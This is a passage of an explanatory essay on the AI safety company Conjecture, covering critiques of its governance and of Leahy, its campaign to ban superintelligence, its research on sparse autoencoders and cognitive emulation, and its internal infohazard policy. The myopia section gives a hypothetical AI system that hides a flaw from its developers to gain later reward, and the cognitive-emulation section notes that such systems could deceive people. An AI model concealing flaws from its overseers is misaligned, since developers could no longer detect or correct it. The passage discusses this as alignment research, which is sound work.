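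The critics estimated that outside investors owned about a third of Conjecture, and believed many of those investors had little interest in alignment. They expected the company to struggle with products and then turn to training larger models. They also reported that it had tried to raise a second round from funders sympathetic to effective altruism and largely failed. They suggested a "springing" arrangement, in which voting control would pass to an independent board once the company reached a certain value or AGI seemed close.

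The critics described OpenAI as better governed because a nonprofit controlled its commercial arm. Later events weakened that comparison, since an independent board helps only if it can enforce its decisions. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days after staff and investors objected.

The most serious charges concerned Leahy. The critics said that he told investors and safety funders different stories about how much Conjecture cared about products, and that the company had overstated its standing in the field to governments. They said their sources had asked for confidentiality, so readers could not check these claims. They later clarified that they were accusing Leahy only of giving investors the impression that products came first, not of hiding his interest in safety. That is a milder charge, but investors with that impression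 may well insist that the company prioritize products.

Conjecture's leadership called the document "a hit piece". They accused the critics of using confidential discussions with grant-makers from August 2022, and said much of the information was out of date. They agreed the company's research output had been weak. They also thought the critics were blaming the wrong people for the race to AGI, arguing that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to, not because investors demanded it. The critics answered that more than 90% of the piece came from public information and their own impressions. Within days, they softened their advice against working at Conjecture to a general preference for most other safety organisations.

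One commenter defended Conjecture by arguing that a group looking for rare, large successes will have little to show for most of its life, so critics should judge how it works and how it responds to failure. The commenter had also heard from current or former staff that Leahy was direct with investors about reducing the risk of extinction. Another replied that funders still need some reason to expect a success, and that investors usually want profit. The first commenter was partly persuaded, and accepted that advice against working somewhere should not need stronger evidence than advice in favour. A researcher at another safety group thought Leahy's talks and interviews showed that he did know the subject well enough to advise governments.

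The defence that successes are rare is sound in principle, but people can use it to excuse any amount of failure unless someone says in advance how long to wait. Although 14 months was a short trial, Conjecture's defenders did not offer the threshold that the critics asked for.

### From many bets to a ban

By the time of the critique, Conjecture had already moved away from its original plan to pursue many directions. In February 2023, less than a year after its launch, it announced a new "primary safety proposal" called cognitive emulation, which aimed at AI systems with predictable limits, and put most of its effort into it. Several interpretability researchers then left.

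Conjecture's first product, released in early 2023, was Verbalize, a speech-to-text tool. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* estimated that about a third of the staff worked on products, and described Verbalize as easy to use but no more powerful than OpenAI's free model, Whisper. The critics said they knew of no careful comparison of the two. Verbalize also had several established competitors, which made it an odd choice because Conjecture had expected to find more unbuilt products than it could ever need.

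Leahy's approach to other AI companies also changed. In 2022 he told Trazzi that the people building AGI were overwhelmingly reasonable, and took it as a very good sign that Altman answered his messages even though they disagreed. Conjecture's launch announcement included plans for research, an incubator and products, but not for policy work. A year later, Conjecture's leaders were arguing that anyone who wanted to slow the race should push for a ban on superintelligence and oppose the companies trying to build it.

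In July 2023 Conjecture published advice for the British government's new £100 million AI taskforce, led by Hogarth, who had invested in the company. In October it proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. The countries that signed up would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Leahy also took part in the first AI Safety Summit that year and has testified before Canada's House of Commons, according to Wikipedia.

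Leahy's work at ControlAI continues this campaign. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls on governments to ban the development of superintelligence, and links to a December 2025 Guardian report that scores of British parliamentarians had joined a call to regulate the most powerful systems. Ashby reported in *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming* (2026) that Leahy wants superintelligence to be illegal everywhere and compares it to nuclear weapons. Leahy argues that it would be an adversary rather than a weapon or a tool, and would destroy any country that built it.

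If every government believed this, none would have a reason to race, and a ban would be fairly easy to keep. But a government that thinks it has a good chance of controlling superintelligence will still have a reason to race, so the campaign depends on persuading governments that alignment is as hard as Leahy thinks. The campaign does fit his view in 2022 that humanity could solve alignment if it had enough time, because a ban would provide more time. Conjecture tried instead to increase the number of attempts in the time available.

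Conjecture's own plans are harder to follow. It published a roadmap for "Cognitive Software" in December 2024, which was still the newest article on its site in March 2026. Leahy stopped leading the company in 2026, one year before his deadline for being able to turn a billion dollars into research teams.

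## What Conjecture researched and what it kept secret

When Conjecture launched in April 2022, it planned three lines of research. The first was interpretability that would work on models with many billions of parameters. Much existing work traced small circuits of neurons, so Conjecture wanted methods that would scale better, such as training a language model to label neurons. The second was conceptual research on what language models are. The third, also conceptual, was the history and philosophy of alignment. Staff would map the field's approaches, translate between them and revive ideas that people had abandoned too quickly.

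Leahy was optimistic about interpretability. He told Trazzi that people who called neural networks black boxes were "legitimately completely wrong", because anyone who studied the internals closely would find a lot of structure.

### Leahy's idea of a partial solution

Leahy expected the first workable solutions to constrain AI rather than explain it in full. He pointed out that nobody can compute the best plan for a whole economy, because that would require simulating every person and transaction. A few well-chosen constraints make such problems manageable. For instance, a farmer who plants a field with a single crop can predict the harvest much more easily. Leahy thought that developers could similarly enforce some property on neural networks, and that this would lead to the proofs or strong arguments he wanted about them.

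His example was myopia, where a system optimizes only for its immediate step. Suppose a system loses 1 point now by hiding a flaw from its developers and gains 10 points later. A fully myopic system has no reason to hide the flaw, but a system that values later points at more than a tenth of present ones does. If the later gain is 1,000 points, that threshold drops to a thousandth. Near-myopia is therefore not enough, and developers would need some way to look inside the network and confirm that it is fully myopic.

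A network can also be myopic while the system around it is not. A language model writes one fragment of text at a time and may optimize for nothing beyond the next one. But the text can contain a ten-year plan, and software that acts on the text will carry it out. Leahy offered myopia as an example of the kind of solution he expected, not as a finished proposal.

"Simulators", Conjecture's best-known post of 2022, dealt with a similar gap. Two researchers wrote it under the shared pseudonym janus. They argued that a model like GPT-3 is a simulator that can produce many characters, rather than an agent with goals. Given the opening of a legal letter, the model continues it as a lawyer would, without being a lawyer. On this view, a character may have long-term goals even if the model has none, so asking what goals the model has may be the wrong question.

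### Sparse autoencoders

Conjecture's most influential result came in December 2022, when Lee Sharkey, Beren Millidge and Dan Braun published an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. A layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, or activations, one for each neuron. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers couldn't assign each one a single meaning. Anthropic had recently proposed an explanation called superposition, in which a network represents more features (roughly, concepts) than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. This works because only a few features are active at once.

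Two neurons, for example, can represent three features. Suppose feature A points along the first neuron, B along the second, and C halfway between them. If both neurons read 2, then either A and B are both active at strength 2, or C alone is active at about 2.8. If features rarely occur together, C alone is the better guess, and it has the lower total strength (2.8 instead of 4).

A sparse autoencoder makes this kind of guess automatically. It is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and tries to rebuild each set of activations from only a few of them. Training minimises this quantity:

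loss = reconstruction error + α × total strength of the active features

The reconstruction error is the gap between the rebuilt activations and the originals, and α sets the size of the penalty for using features. The autoencoder uses too many features if α is too low and too few if α is too high.

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so the team first made artificial data from features they had chosen. They used twice as many features as dimensions, with some more common than others and some tending to occur together. For each true feature, they found the closest direction in the learned dictionary and measured how well the two matched. The autoencoder recovered the features almost completely for any α from about 0.03 to 0.3, and even when the dictionary was several times too large. This surprised the team, who had thought the autoencoder might rebuild the data well from the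 wrong features.

The method did less well on a small six-layer language model than on the artificial data. The model's true features were unknown, so the team relied on three indirect signs that had worked on the artificial data: whether parts of an oversized dictionary went unused, whether the loss stayed flat over a range of α, and whether dictionaries of different sizes learned the same features. Even the largest dictionaries had no unused parts, and dictionaries of different sizes often disagreed. The team took this as very weak evidence that a model only 256 numbers wide held more than 100,000 features, or about 400 per number. If that was right, extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training them.

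Sharkey later regretted publishing that figure because many people had read too much into it. He suspected that the team had not trained the autoencoders for long enough, and he thought the penalty made them underestimate how active each feature was. A reader confirmed the effect of the penalty with a simple case. If the true strength is 2 and the loss for a guess of x is (2 − x)² + x, the best guess is 1.5.

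Outside researchers still took up the method. They reproduced the artificial-data result and shared their own code, because Conjecture's was proprietary. In 2023 two teams applied the method to real language models. Anthropic's team tried dictionaries of up to about 131,000 features on a layer of 512 neurons. Sharkey supervised the other team, whose paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), appeared at a leading machine-learning conference. Sharkey estimated that the interim report had sped up this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months.

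Sparse autoencoders are the most lasting part of Conjecture's 2022 interpretability work, but their value for safety is still uncertain. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) called them a popular tool, but found that they score about as well on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, as on trained ones. A good score therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the concepts a network uses. Sharkey also thought that the features were probably too fine-grained, and that the method left out how they interact. As of 2026, nobody can use the method to show that a network will never do certain things, which is what Leahy wanted to show.

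### How good was the research?

Three weeks before the autoencoder report, Conjecture's leaders wrote in *Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work* (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022) that most of their efforts had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". They also wrote that experienced researchers had not found "Simulators" helpful, and that the philosophical work had mostly pointed at the hard part of the problem without solving any of it.

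The leaders were equally blunt about their main interpretability paper, on the "polytope lens", and called its practical use "negligible". In many networks, the pattern of which neurons are on and off divides the space of activations into regions, or polytopes, and within each region the network performs a single simple calculation. The team found that these regions mixed unrelated concepts less than neurons did, but this did not show how to interpret a network better.

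They also thought they had spent too long polishing their work, partly to impress funders and partly to avoid embarrassment. They would now run short projects and publish sooner, even if some of the results were stupid. They still believed in making many bets, but with limited money they would concentrate on one agenda. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, agreed that Conjecture had not reached the core of the problem and strongly supported publishing short experiments. Alex Flint, another reader, was less sure about working faster. Flint replied that progress in alignment had come from staring at a problem for a long time, and asked how the company would choose its two-week projects.

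*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, published anonymously in June 2023, argued that Conjecture already published too readily. It judged most of the company's public research worse than the average machine-learning conference paper, and at best good enough for a workshop. It said that posts left assumptions unstated, relied on cherry-picked evidence and did not make clear how confident the writers were, and it recommended internal review before publication. It also found many posts hard to follow, although Conjecture thought they were too polished.

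The critics thought "Simulators" was helpful to newcomers but not very original, and that its bolder claims lacked evidence. They also said it ended by suggesting that a model playing a superintelligent AI would be superintelligent. One commenter replied that the post makes no such claim. Another called the post the most important conceptual breakthrough of 2022. A third, who had known some of the founders at EleutherAI, said the main idea dated from 2021 or earlier and still wasn't rigorous enough after another year of work.

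A commenter who defended Conjecture said it had never meant its preliminary reports to be conference papers. The commenter knew independent researchers who had changed direction because of the autoencoder report and a November 2022 post about breaking a model's weights into simpler components. The critics accepted this as a point in Conjecture's favour, but said a fair assessment had to count the failures too.

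Their verdict was reasonable for most of the work but too harsh on the autoencoders, since the follow-up paper met the conference standard within a year. Early research is hard to judge, and the interim report's results on the one real model it covered had looked unimpressive. Conjecture benefited little from the follow-up paper's success because Sharkey was among the researchers who left after the company changed direction.

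### Cognitive emulation

In February 2023, Leahy and Alfour proposed cognitive emulation, an approach to building AI systems that reason as people do instead of giving good answers for alien reasons. *What is Conjecture's research agenda?* explains that this does not mean simulating brains or neurons.

Under the proposal, developers would give up some power in return for predictability. One commenter on the 2023 critique described it as breaking a big black box into smaller, more trustworthy pieces, and expected leading AI companies to need something like it once they had an AGI they couldn't trust. The critics thought it looked extremely difficult, but couldn't assess it properly because Conjecture was withholding the details as infohazards. They suggested that Conjecture show the plan to a few trusted researchers. Wasil also had questions about the proposal and co-wrote a post about them,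 listed on LessWrong, in March 2023.

One difficulty is that a system may write out human-like steps that have little to do with how it reached its answer. Testing each piece separately would help, though pieces that are safe on their own may not be safe together. Another is that people deceive each other, so a system that faithfully copied human reasoning could deceive people too.

### The infohazard policy

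Conjecture kept its work confidential by default from the start because, Leahy told Trazzi, alignment research can raise capabilities by accident. For example, someone might adjust a network to make it easier to interpret and find that it had suddenly become five times more efficient. He also thought that making a model better at doing what people want almost always makes it more powerful. He compared secrecy to wearing a seatbelt. Conjecture expected to publish most of its work, but since nobody can undo a publication, it would keep each result private until it knew that sharing was safe.

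Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, dated 29 July 2022, turned this into rules. It covered only information that would speed up the arrival of AGI, such as code, techniques or theories for training networks faster. Staff also could not reveal that Conjecture used, or was interested in, a particular published technique of this kind, because that would draw attention to it. Every project was assigned one of three levels of secrecy.

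| Level | Who may know | What it takes to make it more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals named on a written list | Every project member and the coordinator must agree |
| Private | Groups named in a document, such as another alignment organisation | Every project member must agree, along with a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Nothing, but nobody can reliably take it back |

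Conjecture was still choosing the outsiders and considering Yudkowsky and Christiano, among others. Making a project more secret was easier. Whoever proposed it had to persuade only the coordinator and, in most cases, the project's leader.

Leahy was the coordinator and had access to every secret. Alfour, Black and Shimi were next in line for the role. Anyone could ask Leahy to make a new project secret, and he needed a good reason to refuse. The people who knew a secret could object before anyone new learned it. Leahy settled any disagreement and could veto even a unanimous choice. He also decided whether a leak was deliberate, and the company would dismiss anyone who had leaked a secret deliberately. If Leahy was the suspect, Alfour would decide.

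Leahy wanted employees to need "zero social capital" to ask for secrecy. He had heard that safety staff at DeepMind met resistance when they wanted to withhold the Chinchilla paper, which showed how to train better models with the same computing power. In its policy, Conjecture also warned staff against bragging to romantic partners and acknowledged that secrecy could be lonely. Many employees were young immigrants who socialised mainly with colleagues and mostly talked about work, and Conjecture thought stressed or isolated people were more likely to leak.

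### The arithmetic of secrets

Conjecture limited access because a secret gets harder to keep as more people learn it. If n people each keep every secret with probability p, independently of one another, the probability that they all do is pⁿ. The policy gives the results for 30 people, and the results for five come from the same formula.

| Chance that each person keeps every secret | All 5 do | All 30 do |
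|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |

Dividing people into separate groups mainly limits the damage from a leak. Suppose 30 people work on six secrets, and each person has a 5% chance of leaking everything they know. If everyone knows all six secrets, there is a 79% chance of losing all of them, and the average loss is 4.7 secrets. If six teams of five each know one secret, the chance of at least one leak is still 79%, but the average loss falls to 1.4. This calculation leaves out the coordinator, who knows all six.

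### Objections to the policy

The same arithmetic makes it harder to lower a project's secrecy as more people learn the secret. If each member has a 95% chance of agreeing to share it more widely, a team of five will agree unanimously 77% of the time, but a group of 30 only 21% of the time. One reader noticed this problem and wanted a rule that depended less on the size of the group. A commenter from Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, objected to unanimous decisions in general and suggested giving one person the decision, subject to a veto by several others. The commenter also expected outside reviewers to take months and proposed a deadline of about one month.

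The Lightcone commenter also worried that a busy coordinator could delay every project, and suggested time limits, such as answering requests to share private information the same day. Another concern was that Leahy would have nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with, because nobody else would know all the secrets, so the commenter suggested that two people should know everything.

A second person would also help with the 2023 critics' objection that the policy gave Leahy too much power. Employees who couldn't see most of the company's work, they argued, couldn't tell whether it was adding to the danger. They pointed out that protests by Google's staff had led the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a military AI contract. They also noted that Leahy or a majority of the owners could overturn the policy. One commenter replied that Leahy had no incentive to betray the world,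 since he would die along with everyone else. But he could misjudge a project's risks in good faith, and secrecy reduced the number of people who could correct him.

Another reader complained that the document described a process but gave little help in deciding what counted as an infohazard, and wondered whether the real criteria were secret. Under the policy, staff should start a technical or conceptual project as secret if it "could conceivably lead to capabilities progress", but they could discuss a useful idea freely if the risk was very small. By Leahy's own argument, the first rule covers most alignment research, and the policy did not explain how to judge the risk for the second. Conjecture planned to write better guidelines after a few months' trial.

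Secrecy can also slow alignment more than it slows capabilities. One critic of strict secrecy argued that capabilities researchers already share their work freely and build on each other's results, so alignment researchers who share only within small groups fall further behind. Conjecture accepted part of this argument, estimating in its policy that 99% of ideas are not solutions and are valuable only because they help other people think. The autoencoder report is an example, since other teams did the work that made it useful.

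By November 2022 many people and organisations had praised the policy, but none had publicly committed to a similar one. Leahy and colleagues knew of only one organisation that had adopted one privately.

In 2026 Anthropic gave a similar reason for withholding evidence from METR's published assessment, describing its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company would want to keep such information from competitors whether or not it cared about safety, so outsiders can't tell from the redactions alone which motive mattered more. However, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Conjecture told its staff to admit they were keeping secrets if asked directly, but its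 policy gave no outsider the right to examine those secrets and report on them.
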